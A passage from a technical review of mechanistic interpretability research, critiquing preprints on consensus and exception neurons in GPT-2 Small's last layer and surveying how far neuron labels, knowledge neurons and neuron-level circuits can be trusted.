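| 1 of 7 | +32.6% | 7% | +0.094 |
| 2 of 7 | +31.6% | 7% | +0.045 |
| 3 of 7 | +26.7% | 8% | +0.030 |
| 4 of 7 | +19.1% | 12% | +0.014 |
| 5 of 7 | +17.6% | 20% | −0.004 |
| 6 of 7 | +14.7% | 26% | −0.014 |
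| 7 of 7 | +10.1% | 16% | −0.020 |

At full consensus, the MLP improves perplexity but lowers the mean probability of the correct token. For example, if it changed the probabilities of two correct tokens from 0.9 to 0.8 and from 0.01 to 0.05, their mean probability would fall from 0.455 to 0.425, but their perplexity would improve from about 10.5 to 5.

| | Without the MLP | With the MLP |
|---|---|---|
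| Probability of the first token | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Probability of the second token | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mean probability | 0.455 | 0.425 |
| Perplexity | 10.5 | 5.0 |

The mean falls because the first token's probability drops by 0.1, from 0.9 to 0.8, while the second's rises by only 0.04, from 0.01 to 0.05. Perplexity improves because it depends on ratios, and the second token has become five times as likely while the first has lost only a ninth of its probability.

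Perplexity is the better measure here because GPT-2's training minimised log-loss. Overconfidence can also raise mean probability. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the more likely one is correct 60 per cent of the time. A model that gives it a probability of 0.6 assigns the correct token 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average. A model that always gives it a probability of 1 averages 0.60, although it is certain of the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time and its log-loss is infinite. A layer that reduces unwarranted confidence can therefore look harmful by mean probability.

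Stolfo and colleagues describe N2378 as a hedge that slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Layer 11 may do the same at full consensus. Balogh's own counts offer some support for this. At 7 of 7, the MLP makes the correct token the model's first choice in 7,674 cases and displaces it in 3,530, a net gain on about 5 per cent of the tokens at that level. However, the March preprint also finds that the MLP worsens the correct token's average rank by 4.9 places at full consensus. This favours Balogh's reading, though a few tokens far down the list can strongly affect an average rank.

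The layer still changes the model's predictions on these tokens. Balogh measured how much the MLP changes the whole distribution over next tokens, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence is 0.414 when no consensus neuron is active and 0.212 when all seven are.

About 61 per cent of the MLP's total benefit falls on tokens with at least five active consensus neurons, where the MLP is counterproductive according to the program. The benefit per token is smaller there, but these tokens make up nearly three quarters of the text. This error matters in practice because Balogh suggests saving computation by skipping the MLP at full consensus, and leaves open how much this would raise overall perplexity. The March data are enough for an estimate. An MLP in the last layer affects only the prediction at its own position, so the average increase in loss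 is the share of tokens at full consensus multiplied by the increase per token, 0.259 × 0.096 ≈ 0.025. This corresponds to a rise of about 2.5 per cent in perplexity, which is more than the rise from removing all 20 exception neurons everywhere.

### Two ways of counting an active neuron

Comparing the preprints is also risky because they define an active neuron differently. In March, Balogh counted a neuron as active when its GELU output exceeded 0.1. In April, Balogh used the absolute value of the output. GELU gives outputs below −0.1 for inputs between about −1.5 and −0.25, so the April rule also counts neurons with inputs in that range as active. For example, a consensus neuron with an output of −0.15 subtracts a little of its output vector from the stream, but the April rule counts it toward the consensus.

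| Measurement | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| N2123 active at the 0.1 threshold | 11.3% of tokens | 70.9% |
| N2123 above 1.0 | 6.2% | 11.3% |
| N2 active | 78.3% | 88.4% |
| No consensus neuron active | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| All seven active | 25.9% | 38.1% |

The new rule could explain most of these changes, but not the second row. GELU outputs never fall below about −0.17, so taking the absolute value makes no difference at a threshold of 1.0. Both preprints use the same model and a sample of about half a million tokens from the same Wikipedia corpus. One of the figures must be wrong, or the preprints differ in some way that neither describes.

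Balogh's explanation of the higher threshold makes the conflict worse. The April preprint describes N2123's activations as a large cluster near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5. The neuron cannot output −0.3, so the large cluster would have to be positive, and the March rule would have counted the neuron as active on those tokens. But only 3.4 per cent of tokens in the March data have an N2123 activation between 0.1 and 0.5.

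The tokens with no active consensus neurons also cannot be the same in both preprints. Without the MLP, the model's perplexity on the March preprint's group of tokens is 7.7, so the geometric mean of the correct token's probability is 1/7.7, or 0.13. The model's top choice is always at least as likely as the correct token, and an arithmetic mean is never below a geometric one, so the top choice must have an average probability of at least 0.13. The April preprint reports 0.057 for this average before the MLP acts.

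"No consensus" also seems to mean different things in March and April. In March, the tokens at zero consensus were followed by the most predictable tokens, with a perplexity of 5.4 for the intact model, compared with 39.5 at full consensus. In April, they are the tokens where the model is least sure of what comes next. Yet the April preprint repeats the March figure of 94.3 percentage points for the link between consensus and N2123. That link needs measuring again under the new rule before it can support the 27-neuron program.

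### Which neurons are more active on exceptions?

If the 20 exception neurons belong to a separate path, most of them should be active more often on exception tokens than elsewhere. To test this, the April preprint divides each neuron's rate of activity during exceptions by its rate over all tokens. The ratio is 1.33 for N584, 1.30 for N2378, 1.22 for N737, 1.08 for N1602 and 1.07 for N611. N2123 has a ratio of 1.41, but only because Balogh uses it to define exceptions. Fifteen named neurons have ratios between 0.98 and 1.01, so they are active about as often during exceptions as in the text as a whole. Five consensus neurons, which should be less active during exceptions, have ratios between 0.96 and 1.01.

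These results seem to contradict the tiers. According to the tier table, every Differentiator is active on at least 35 per cent of exception tokens, but the table of ratios gives 8.3 per cent for N584. The table of ratios probably uses the looser threshold for N2123, which would make exceptions 70.9 per cent of the text instead of 11.3 per cent. N584 is active on 6.2 per cent of all tokens, so it could then be active on at most 6.2/70.9, or 8.7 per cent, of exception tokens, which is close to the reported 8.3 per cent. The largest possible ratio would be 1/0.709, or 1.41, so the low ratios would be less surprising than they look. But the preprint's survey of layers gives a maximum of 2.0 for layer 11, which would be impossible on this definition.

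This reading removes the contradiction for N584, but it doesn't make the other neurons look specific to exceptions. A neuron active only on genuine exceptions would have a ratio of 1.41 under the loose definition. The 15 neurons with ratios near 1 are active about as often where N2123 is close to zero as they are elsewhere. Judged only by when they are on, at most a handful of neurons look specific to exceptions. The rest might still activate weakly on most tokens and strongly on exceptions. That would be compatible with the Core's large share of the output norm, but it would weaken the idea that a person can read the program from which neurons are on.

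The tier table has a related weakness, since it gives each tier's rate of activity on exception tokens but not on other tokens. N611, for instance, belongs to a tier whose members are active on 35 to 88 per cent of exceptions. But N611 is active on 67 per cent of all tokens, so even 88 per cent would be a modest increase.

### Is the structure confined to the last layer?

Balogh claims that legible routing appears only in layer 11, but this compares a hand-picked set of neurons in that layer with the results of an automatic search in the others. The automatic search also missed the Core in layer 11. The layer-by-layer figures below show how much the finding depends on the method. They are the highest Jaccard similarity Balogh reports for any pair of neurons.

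| Layers | Method | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Automatic | 0.06–0.16 |
| 4–6 | Automatic | 0.13–0.18 |
| 7–9 | Automatic | 0.26–0.36 |
| 10 | Automatic | 0.384 |
| 11 | Automatic | 0.123 |
| 11 | Neurons already known | 0.998 |

The automatic search alone would rank layer 10 as the most structured layer and layer 11 among the least. In March, Balogh had found that the exception neuron's activity changed steadily with the consensus count in every layer from 7 to 11. This fits a gradual development at least as well as a sudden change in the last layer.

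The March tests on larger models can't resolve this, because Balogh examined neurons with the same numbers in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, where those numbers belong to unrelated neurons. In the last layer of GPT-2 Large, neuron 2123 became more active as the supposed consensus grew, firing on 1.6 per cent of tokens when consensus was zero and 10.1 per cent when it was three. This is the opposite of the pattern in GPT-2 Small. A fair test would repeat the whole search in each model's last layer, which Balogh acknowledges still needs to be done.

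### A readout can be useful without controlling anything

Balogh claims only that the program is diagnostic, and these objections do not refute that. A readout can predict where a layer matters even if removing the readout changes nothing. The best evidence that this one does is that removing the MLP does less damage as the consensus count rises, falling at every step from 43.3 to 10.1 per cent. Balogh chose the neurons for their relation to the MLP's nonlinearity, not to the loss, so the search did not guarantee this result. Seven on-off values out of 3,072 give a useful ranking of tokens by how much the model depends on the layer.

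The readout is much better at ranking large groups of tokens than at classifying single ones. In the March preprint, Balogh trained a decision tree that uses at most three yes-or-no tests on neurons to predict whether a linear map is good enough for a token. It was right 80.7 per cent of the time on held-out data, compared with 74.7 per cent for always giving the more common answer. Nobody has compared the consensus count with simpler predictors of the layer's importance, such as the current token or the model's confidence before the MLP acts. If one of these did equally well, the neurons would be a readout of something easier to measure.

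Balogh did test the readout on one new kind of text, garden-path sentences, whose grammar readers misinterpret at first. One pair was "After the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle" and the same sentence with "scratched" instead of "struggled". After "scratched", "the vet" could be the object until "took" shows that it isn't. Balogh reports that the model's surprisal at this disambiguating word was higher in the version with the ambiguous verb in 10 of 15 pairs, by a median of 3.1 bits. N2123's average activation was nearly the same in both versions (0.102 and 0.105). Balogh concludes that the exception neurons respond to uncertainty about vocabulary, not to the need to reinterpret a sentence.

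The individual results in the preprint don't support the first step. In the 15 pairs it lists, the ambiguous verb leads to more surprise in 8 cases and less in 7, and the median difference is 0.3 bits. Balogh gives the test statistic as 12, with a p-value of 0.018, but calculating it from these values gives 50, which is far from significant. If surprise hardly differed between the two versions, N2123 had little to respond to, and the experiment doesn't show what it detects.

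### Tests that are still missing

Neither preprint reports the experiments that would bear most directly on whether the 27 neurons account for the layer's routing.

| Experiment | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|
| Keep the 27 neurons and fix all others at their means | Much of the MLP's benefit survives |
| Remove the seven consensus neurons, alone and with the other 20 | Tokens on the ordinary path suffer most from losing the seven |
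| Remove random sets of 20 with similar activity and output norms | Few sets raise perplexity by 2.1% |
| Swap the remaining neurons' activations between tokens with the same on-off pattern in the 27 | Perplexity rises little |
| Predict the cost of removing the MLP on new text from the 27 neurons and from simpler measures | The 27 predict it better |

The first experiment is the standard test of faithfulness, and the 27 neurons would probably do badly on it. Balogh says the remaining neurons make the adjustment to context, so keeping only the 27 should leave mostly a push towards common function words. That would be evidence that the 27 don't account for the layer's output, but they might still account for its routing.

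Swapping the remaining neurons' activations between tokens is a fairer test of routing. If the on-off pattern of the 27 determines which computation a token receives, two tokens with the same pattern should receive the same kind of computation, although the details may differ. A swap between two such tokens would exchange those details, so it would inevitably do some damage. The researcher would need to compare this with the damage from swaps between randomly chosen tokens. If the same-pattern swaps did clearly less damage, that would be the first causal evidence that the 27 summarise the state of the layer.

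The simplest control to run is a comparison with random sets of neurons. If the MLP's benefit were spread evenly over its neurons, any 20 would account for about 0.001 of loss, or 0.1 per cent of perplexity. The named neurons account for far more, but we can't tell whether that is unusual for neurons with such large outputs without comparing them to random sets matched for output size.

All of Balogh's tier removals set neurons to zero, which risks spoofing, and let the final normalisation change in response. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a way to isolate the normalisation's role. They gradually replaced the normalisation steps in GPT-2 models with fixed linear ones while training the models a little further. GPT-2 Small's loss on web text was then 3.08, compared with 3.10 for the original model and 3.01 for a copy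 that received the same extra training but kept its normalisation.

The team then examined three last-layer neurons in GPT-2 Medium that regulate the model's confidence. Fixing any of them at its mean raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without normalisation. Repeating the tier removals in the modified GPT-2 Small would show how much of the 2.1 per cent depends on the same mechanism. Baroni and colleagues caution that the modified models are similar but not identical to the originals, so the first step would be to check that the 27 neurons behave as before.

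No independent team appears to have published a replication of either preprint. The closest work is an earlier study by Stolfo and colleagues. It covers four of the 27 neurons but doesn't test the consensus count or the tiers. Balogh has made code available for both preprints. A single run of GPT-2 Small over the same Wikipedia text would settle whether N2123 exceeds 1.0 on 6.2 or 11.3 per cent of tokens.

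## Can the names given to neurons be trusted?

A neuron can affect a model's predictions and still have the wrong name. The March and April preprints use the same model and corpus but give N2 and N2460 different names. In March, Balogh labels N2 "general punctuation" and N2460 "content words". In April, N2 is labeled "clausal continuation" and is silent at clause boundaries, where much punctuation appears. N2460 is labeled "relational embedding" and is active on words such as "an", "into" and "per". Balogh cautions in the March preprint that the labels are based on the tokens that activate each neuron most and have not been independently validated.

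### How a neuron gets its name

Usually, a person or another language model names a neuron by reading a list of the tokens that activate it most and guessing what they have in common. A name can also come from the neuron's output vector, which shows what the neuron does when it is active but not which inputs activate it. Gurnee and colleagues used patterns in the weights to identify neurons that predict that the next token will, or will not, belong to a particular set. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) mentions two other approaches. Some researchers compare the places where a neuron is active with the places where a concept occurs, and others construct an artificial input that activates the neuron as strongly as possible.

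A list of top tokens covers very little of what a frequently active neuron does. N2 is active on 88.4 per cent of the 512,000 tokens in Balogh's April sample, or about 452,600 tokens. The 20 that activate it most strongly make up about 0.004 per cent of those, and the rest may not resemble them.

We can check a neuron's name by using it to predict when the neuron is active on new text. Precision is the share of tokens fitting the label on which the neuron is active, and recall is the share of the neuron's active tokens that fit the label. N2 is active on 88.4 per cent of tokens. Suppose "clausal continuation" applied to 10 per cent of tokens and N2 were active on all of them. Precision would be 1, but recall would be only 0.10/0.884, or 0.11. The empty label "any token" would do much better, with a precision of 0.884 and a recall of 1. A useful label for a neuron that is active most of the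 time therefore has to predict when it is inactive. Balogh gives such figures for N2600, which is active on 79.2 per cent of all tokens but only 1.8 per cent of occurrences of "natural" and 3.1 per cent of "social". These are extreme cases picked from the same corpus used to derive the label, so they illustrate it but don't test it.

The other check is to intervene on the neurons and see whether the effect matches the name. If the Differentiators suppress wrong candidates, zeroing them should make those candidates more likely. When removing tiers, Balogh measured overall perplexity, which could rise for many other reasons. Balogh also added the tiers one at a time, which does address the claim, but did this for only 12 prompts.

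### A different meaning in every dataset

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that top examples can badly mislead. BERT, a Google model, fills in missing words using the text on both sides. The researchers fed it 624,712 sentences from four collections and took the final vector at a special first position, which is often used to summarize the whole sentence. For each of several coordinates of this vector, they read the ten sentences with the highest values in one collection.

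For coordinate 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date. In those from novels, characters took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag, pocket or coat. Someone who had looked at only one collection could have confidently given the coordinate a name that didn't fit the other two.

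The other coordinates gave similar results. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top-ten list or a random draw. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 coordinates, but for only 4 of 29 random sets. Across the four collections, the average coordinate had 2.5 different patterns. The annotators also found patterns for 27 of 33 directions chosen at random, so a clear theme among a coordinate's top sentences is not evidence that the coordinate is special.

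Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's vector space. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to come from one cluster and share a topic, even if the direction is unrelated to that topic. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since they differed widely in how often they found one.

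Some directions had meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by their value on a coordinate and counted how often common words occurred in each. For 1.6 per cent of coordinate-word pairs, the word's frequency rose from each group to the next in all four collections, or fell in all four. If the order of the groups were random, this would happen for about one pair in 100 million. Such trends over a coordinate's whole range are better evidence for a name than the ten most extreme sentences.

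These coordinates belong to the residual stream, so they are not neurons in the sense used here. The residual stream lacks the privileged basis of an MLP's hidden layer, so neurons might compare better with random directions. Naming neurons from one collection of text is still risky, though, and Balogh labelled the 27 neurons from Wikipedia alone.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that some neurons are less prone to this problem. It studies neurons that are each associated with predicting one particular next token, and it takes examples for each neuron from at least two parts of a varied text collection. It acknowledges that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its maximum activity only in a specific context, and it leaves activity below the maximum range for later work.

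### Labels written by a language model

Going through lists by hand is slow, so in 2023 Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small. GPT-4 then tried to predict each neuron's activations from its label, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied both kinds of test to these labels. For the first, the researchers drew 300 neurons from the best-scoring 0.6 per cent. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fitted each label, then checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the label.

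The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The labels did contain information, because the real pairs scored 0.56 on a measure combining precision and recall, while labels paired with random neurons scored zero. But within this top group, labels that GPT-4 scored higher were not more accurate.

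GPT-4's score can be high for a bad label because it is calculated from only ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about "2001", but this error can lower the score only if "2001" appears in the random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent.

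For the second test, the researchers used activation patching. If a neuron represents years, inserting its value from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer "2001". They chose neurons by their labels and patched them in increasingly large groups, on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, neurons with the right labels worked no better than random ones, though those with number labels did somewhat better. Groups chosen because their activations tracked the concept had much larger effects. The researchers found no individual neuron that changed the model's answer when patched alone, on any task.

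This result is stronger evidence against the labels than against neurons. A correctly named neuron could fail the test because other neurons carry the same information, but that cannot explain why the groups chosen by activation succeeded where the labelled groups failed. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers chose the successful groups using activations on the test inputs, which gave those groups an advantage over the labelled ones.

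Some labels are too vague to test. Huang and colleagues give the example of "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", a label that may or may not include question marks, and note that more than 30 per cent of the labels contain the phrase "related to". Balogh's label for N1831, "discourse coherence", is also too vague, because someone would have to specify which tokens count as coherent before its precision could be measured.

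GPT-4 is more than three years old, and a current model would probably write better labels from the same evidence. But it would still lack evidence such as text from a second collection or the neurons' behaviour at ordinary activations, and it couldn't give a single accurate meaning to a neuron that has several.

Some recent work starts from causal evidence. Arora and colleagues select neurons in Llama by attribution, which scores them by their effect on a chosen output. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), whose subtitle calls features "better analytical lenses than neurons", also uses an attribution method to find its neurons. This ensures that a named neuron has some effect on the output, but the name may still describe that effect incorrectly, which is the issue in the dispute over "knowledge neurons".

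### Do knowledge neurons store knowledge?

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a few MLP neurons in BERT express each fact the model knows. They gave the model prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is", followed by a gap. Let a be a neuron's activation on the prompt and P(v) the probability of "Dublin" when that neuron is set to v. The neuron's score is

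score = a · ∫ P′(αa) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

Here P′ is the rate at which the probability changes as the neuron's value changes. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral in 20 steps, but for a single neuron calculus gives it exactly:

score = P(a) − P(0)

A neuron's score is how much a word's probability drops when that neuron alone is set to zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.40 normally and 0.30 with the neuron set to zero, the score is 0.10.

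For each prompt, the researchers kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one. Across several phrasings of the same fact, they then kept the neurons that most phrasings shared, starting with a cutoff of 70 per cent. They adjusted this cutoff until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The final average, 4.13, is therefore small because of the procedure and not because of something they discovered about BERT.

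Zeroing these neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent of its value on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. The drop is partly a result of the selection method, because these neurons were chosen for how much removing them hurts the answer.

Two other results are more informative. Facts of different kinds, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared an average of only 0.09 neurons out of about four, so the method wasn't just picking the same general-purpose neurons. And when the researchers zeroed the output vectors of 20 neurons common among birthplace facts, perplexity rose by 107 per cent on birthplace prompts but by only 1 per cent on prompts about other kinds of facts. In the three other cases they tried, perplexity on other kinds of facts rose by 4 to 10 per cent, still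 far less than on the kind they erased.

The neurons' activations on new text also fit their name fairly well. On web sentences that mentioned both items in a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the second item hidden, the neurons for that fact had an average activation of 0.485. The average was close to zero on sentences that mentioned only the first item and had a random word hidden. But the hidden word in the first group was always of the right type, such as a city, so the neurons may respond to the relation or to the type of word required. A stricter control would use sentences about the capital of another country.

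Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They looked for neurons behind BERT's choice between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those" before a noun. One neuron in layer 10 stood out for the singular words and one in layer 9 for the plural. Zeroing the plural neuron also made other plural modifiers less likely, including "two" and "several", which the search had not used. By several measures, these neurons were about as localised as the ones for facts, and they lay in the same upper layers.

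If the search finds grammar as readily as facts, its success doesn't show that it has found factual knowledge. That alone doesn't refute Dai and colleagues, since an MLP could hold both. Niu and colleagues also note that zeroing the plural neuron made "scattered" less likely. English permits "scattered rioting", but the word occurs more often with plurals, so the neuron seems to track how often words occur together rather than a grammatical rule.

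Their other main objection is that the effects are too weak. Zeroing the neurons reversed BERT's choice between the two forms in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. This argument is less convincing, because a neuron can contribute to a decision without controlling it. If the right answer has a probability of 0.90, a drop of 29 per cent leaves it at 0.64, and it is still the model's first choice.

Niu and colleagues tested a related editing method, ROME, which changes MLP weights, and found that its edits didn't spread to closely related statements. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL give Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit that made it recommend a lawyer for a "toothache", it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

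Part of the disagreement is about what "knowledge" means. Many of Dai's neurons store a fact if that only requires supporting the answer across several phrasings. The edits fail a stricter test, which requires that changing the stored fact also change whatever follows from it. The experiments support a narrower name, such as "neurons that help produce this answer to this kind of prompt".

### What layer 11 adds to the dispute

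Balogh argues in the April preprint that knowledge neurons in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small are routing neurons that researchers using attribution have mistaken for a store of facts. Balogh's set-up differs from that of Dai and colleagues in almost every respect.

| | Dai and colleagues | Balogh |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT | GPT-2 Small |
| Layers searched | All 12 | Layer 11 |
| Test set | 27,738 facts, several phrasings each | 20 prompts |
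| Neurons kept | About 4 per fact | Top 20 per prompt |
| Overlap between facts | 0.09 neurons for facts of different kinds | The same 8 neurons in 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts |
| Right answer's probability after zeroing | Falls by 29% of its value | Rises by 8.0 percentage points |

On average, 7.3 of each prompt's top 20 neurons are among the 27 named ones, and the eight recurring neurons account for nearly all of this overlap. These are N2, N2460 and N2600 from the consensus group; N2910, N1611 and N2044 from the Core; and N611 and N2173 from the Differentiators. If each appears in at least 16 of 20 prompts, they supply at least 6.4 of the 7.3, and the other 19 named neurons, including N2123, add less than one per prompt in total. The overlap therefore supports a role for eight of the neurons in answering factual prompts, but provides little evidence about the program as a whole.

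Balogh reasons that neurons storing particular facts should differ between "Paris" and "Jupiter". That is a fair objection to calling these eight "knowledge neurons", but it doesn't apply to the neurons in BERT, which did differ between facts.

The rise of 8.0 points is puzzling if Balogh ranked neurons by the score defined above. A high positive score means that zeroing the neuron alone makes the right answer less likely, so zeroing 20 such neurons should normally do the same. It could have the opposite effect if their influences on rival tokens offset each other. A simpler explanation is that Balogh ranked neurons by the size of their effect regardless of direction, which would include neurons that make the right answer less likely. Balogh doesn't specify the ranking method in the preprint. If this explanation is right, the 20 neurons are not the kind that Dai and colleagues named, and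 the rise isn't evidence against their claim.

In another experiment, Balogh used 160 factual prompts and added up the contributions of the remaining neurons, starting with the largest, to test whether these alone, without the rest of the residual stream, would put the right answer among the top ten tokens. They did for 18 prompts (11 per cent), mostly tightly constrained phrases, such as "second" after "300,000 km per". The method failed for all 15 capitals, and "Paris" ranked 6,092nd, although the whole model ranked it fifth.

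This is good evidence that the layer's output doesn't contain the answer on its own, but weaker evidence that the layer contributes no factual information. Suppose the stream already gives "Lyon" and "Paris" much higher logits than every other word, with "Lyon" ahead by 0.5. If the MLP adds 1 to the logit of "Paris", nothing to that of "Lyon", and 3 to those of thousands of irrelevant words, "Paris" will rank very low in the MLP's output, but the MLP will still have changed the top prediction from "Lyon" to "Paris".

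Balogh also moved the activations of the top 20 neurons from a prompt about one country to a prompt about another. This is the most direct test of whether the neurons carry the name of the capital. They did not carry it, as the probability of the first country's capital changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. However, Balogh tested only five pairs of countries and treats the result as illustrative.

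Together, the experiments make it unlikely that the most influential neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer, layer 11, hold individual facts. They provide little evidence about earlier layers, where Balogh's own data show the model does most of its recall. Balogh used a tuned lens, a small trained adjustment that turns the stream after any layer into a prediction, to find where the right token first becomes the top choice. On ordinary Wikipedia text, this happened at some layer for 47 per cent of tokens, but first in layer 11 for only 3 per cent. Balogh also accepts earlier findings that MLPs in middle layers promote correct attributes. ROME assumes that a middle-layer MLP retrieves the fact, so results from the last layer can't show that ROME's edits change only routing, as Balogh suggests they do.

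They don't settle the question for BERT either. BERT predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it, while GPT-2 predicts the next word from only the text before it. Dai and colleagues list nine neurons for three example facts, and at most one of them is in BERT's last layer. Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts or route. Repeating the original search in every layer of GPT-2 Small, with several phrasings of each fact, would be a much closer test.

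### Does a name carry over to another model?

A name would be more useful if it applied to more than one set of weights. Balogh's tests on GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large don't show whether the names for N2123 and the seven consensus neurons apply to those models, because the tests reuse the neurons' numbers, which amounts to picking neurons at random. GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons per layer, so the chance that its neuron 2123 is the counterpart of N2123 is 1 in 4,096, if a counterpart exists.

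The results confirm that Balogh was looking at the wrong neurons. Consensus neurons are by definition active on most tokens, and in GPT-2 Small they are active on about 75 per cent on average. The seven neurons with the same numbers in each of the larger models are active on only about 7 per cent. In GPT-2 Medium, Balogh also examined layer 11, in the middle of the model's 24 layers, whereas the April preprint predicts that the structure will appear in the last layer.

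The March preprint acknowledges in an appendix that these are different neurons. Its main text nevertheless suggests that the pattern might be missing from larger models because a narrow layer may be forced into sharp switching while a wider one isn't. That may be true, but these tests don't support it, because they would have failed whether or not the larger models had consensus neurons of their own.

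Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons by behaviour instead of number, comparing their activations on the same text in GPT-2 models that started from different random weights. The few neurons with consistent counterparts usually had clear interpretations and fell into a small number of families. Names for these neurons are easier to trust because the behaviour they describe emerged in more than one model.

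Gurnee and colleagues found counterparts for 4.16 per cent of the neurons in a model of GPT-2 Small's size. At that rate, about one of 27 randomly chosen neurons would have a counterpart. The rate may be higher for the named neurons, since four of them regulate the model's confidence and Gurnee and colleagues found neurons with that role in several models. Their matching compared models of the same size, so it doesn't show whether neurons in GPT-2 Small have counterparts in GPT-2 Large. But the method would work there too, because all GPT-2 models divide text into the same tokens. One would run both models on the same articles, correlate N2123 with every last-layer neuron in GPT-2 Large, and check on fresh text whether the best match is also active when GPT-2 Large's own consensus neurons are inactive.

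## Where have small sets of neurons accounted for a behaviour?

The most convincing small sets come from narrow tasks with a known right answer, and the best studied of these is subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". Arora and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for the neurons behind this preference. They used four sentence templates. That sentence is an example of one, and examples of the others are "The parents" (followed by "are"), "The athlete that the managers" ("like") and "The athlete that the managers like" ("does"). Each sentence is paired with one whose subject is switched between singular and plural. The score, m, is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one.

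### How RelP chooses the neurons

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. A five-word sentence therefore gives more than two million combinations of neuron and word, far too many to patch one at a time. Arora and colleagues instead estimate all the effects together, using a four-step method called RelP (relevance patching).

1. Run the model on a sentence and on its partner, and record the difference in each neuron's activation, Δv.
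2. Freeze three kinds of number at the values they have on the original sentence: the amount by which each normalisation step divides the stream, the fraction of its input that each activation function lets through, and the attention weights. The model's output on this sentence doesn't change, but its internal operations become much simpler.
3. Work backwards once from m through the simplified model. This gives ∂m/∂v, the change in m for each unit of a neuron's activation.
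4. Multiply the two to get the neuron's score, Δv · ∂m/∂v, average it over all the training pairs, and keep the neurons with the highest scores.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on "secretaries" and 0.5 on "secretary", and each unit of activation raises m by 0.2. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.3.

Step 2 is included because the slope of a curve at one point can be misleading. Llama's activation function, SiLU, multiplies its input z by a fraction that grows from 0 to 1 as z increases. At z = −1.28 the output is −0.28, but the curve is flat there, so an ordinary gradient gives earlier components no credit for that output. If we freeze the fraction at its value of 0.22, they get credit in proportion to what they contributed.

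Llama's neurons need one further correction because each multiplies the SiLU output by a second number that also depends on the stream. Suppose the two inputs to a neuron are 3 and 4 and the frozen fraction is 0.5, so the activation is 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6. Crediting each input with its value times its gradient gives 3 × (0.5 × 4) = 6 for the first and 4 × (0.5 × 3) = 6 for the second, for a total of 12, twice the activation. RelP halves the gradient at every such multiplication so that the credits sum to the activation.

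The main alternative, integrated gradients, averages the slope over a series of intermediate activations. In these experiments, RelP used one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients, and found better sets of neurons. Its advantage is less clear for larger components. On a public benchmark for locating attention heads and whole MLPs, RelP's average error was 0.08, the same as a simpler gradient method's.

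RelP's simplifications affect only which neurons the researchers choose. To test a set, they ablated neurons in the original model on sentence pairs they had not used in the search.

### What the 200 neurons are

About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness scores, averaged over the four templates. That is roughly one in 11,000 of the available combinations of neuron and word.

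A neuron that matters at two words counts twice towards a circuit's size. In a larger circuit of 500 for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12,056 of layer 19 appears at "secretaries", "near" and "cars", so the circuit has fewer than 500 distinct neurons. But each template has its own circuit, so all four templates together may need more than 200 neurons.

In the 500-neuron circuit, the important neurons at the subject and the preposition are mostly in the middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. Neuron 4,140 of layer 17, for example, has high positive activations on plural nouns in several languages, including English abbreviations such as "EVs". At the last word before the verb, the important neurons are mostly in the final layers and relate to the form of the verb.

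The labels are less impressive. The automatic description of neuron 4,140 begins "words indicating qualities or categories", and the researchers recognised the plurals by reading the examples themselves. Llama's neurons can also have large negative activations, so each has two descriptions, one for each sign. Neuron 11,158 of layer 30 is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. It has the highest attribution score listed for this template, but a short name that covered both signs would be hard to find.

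### Why hidden activations give smaller circuits

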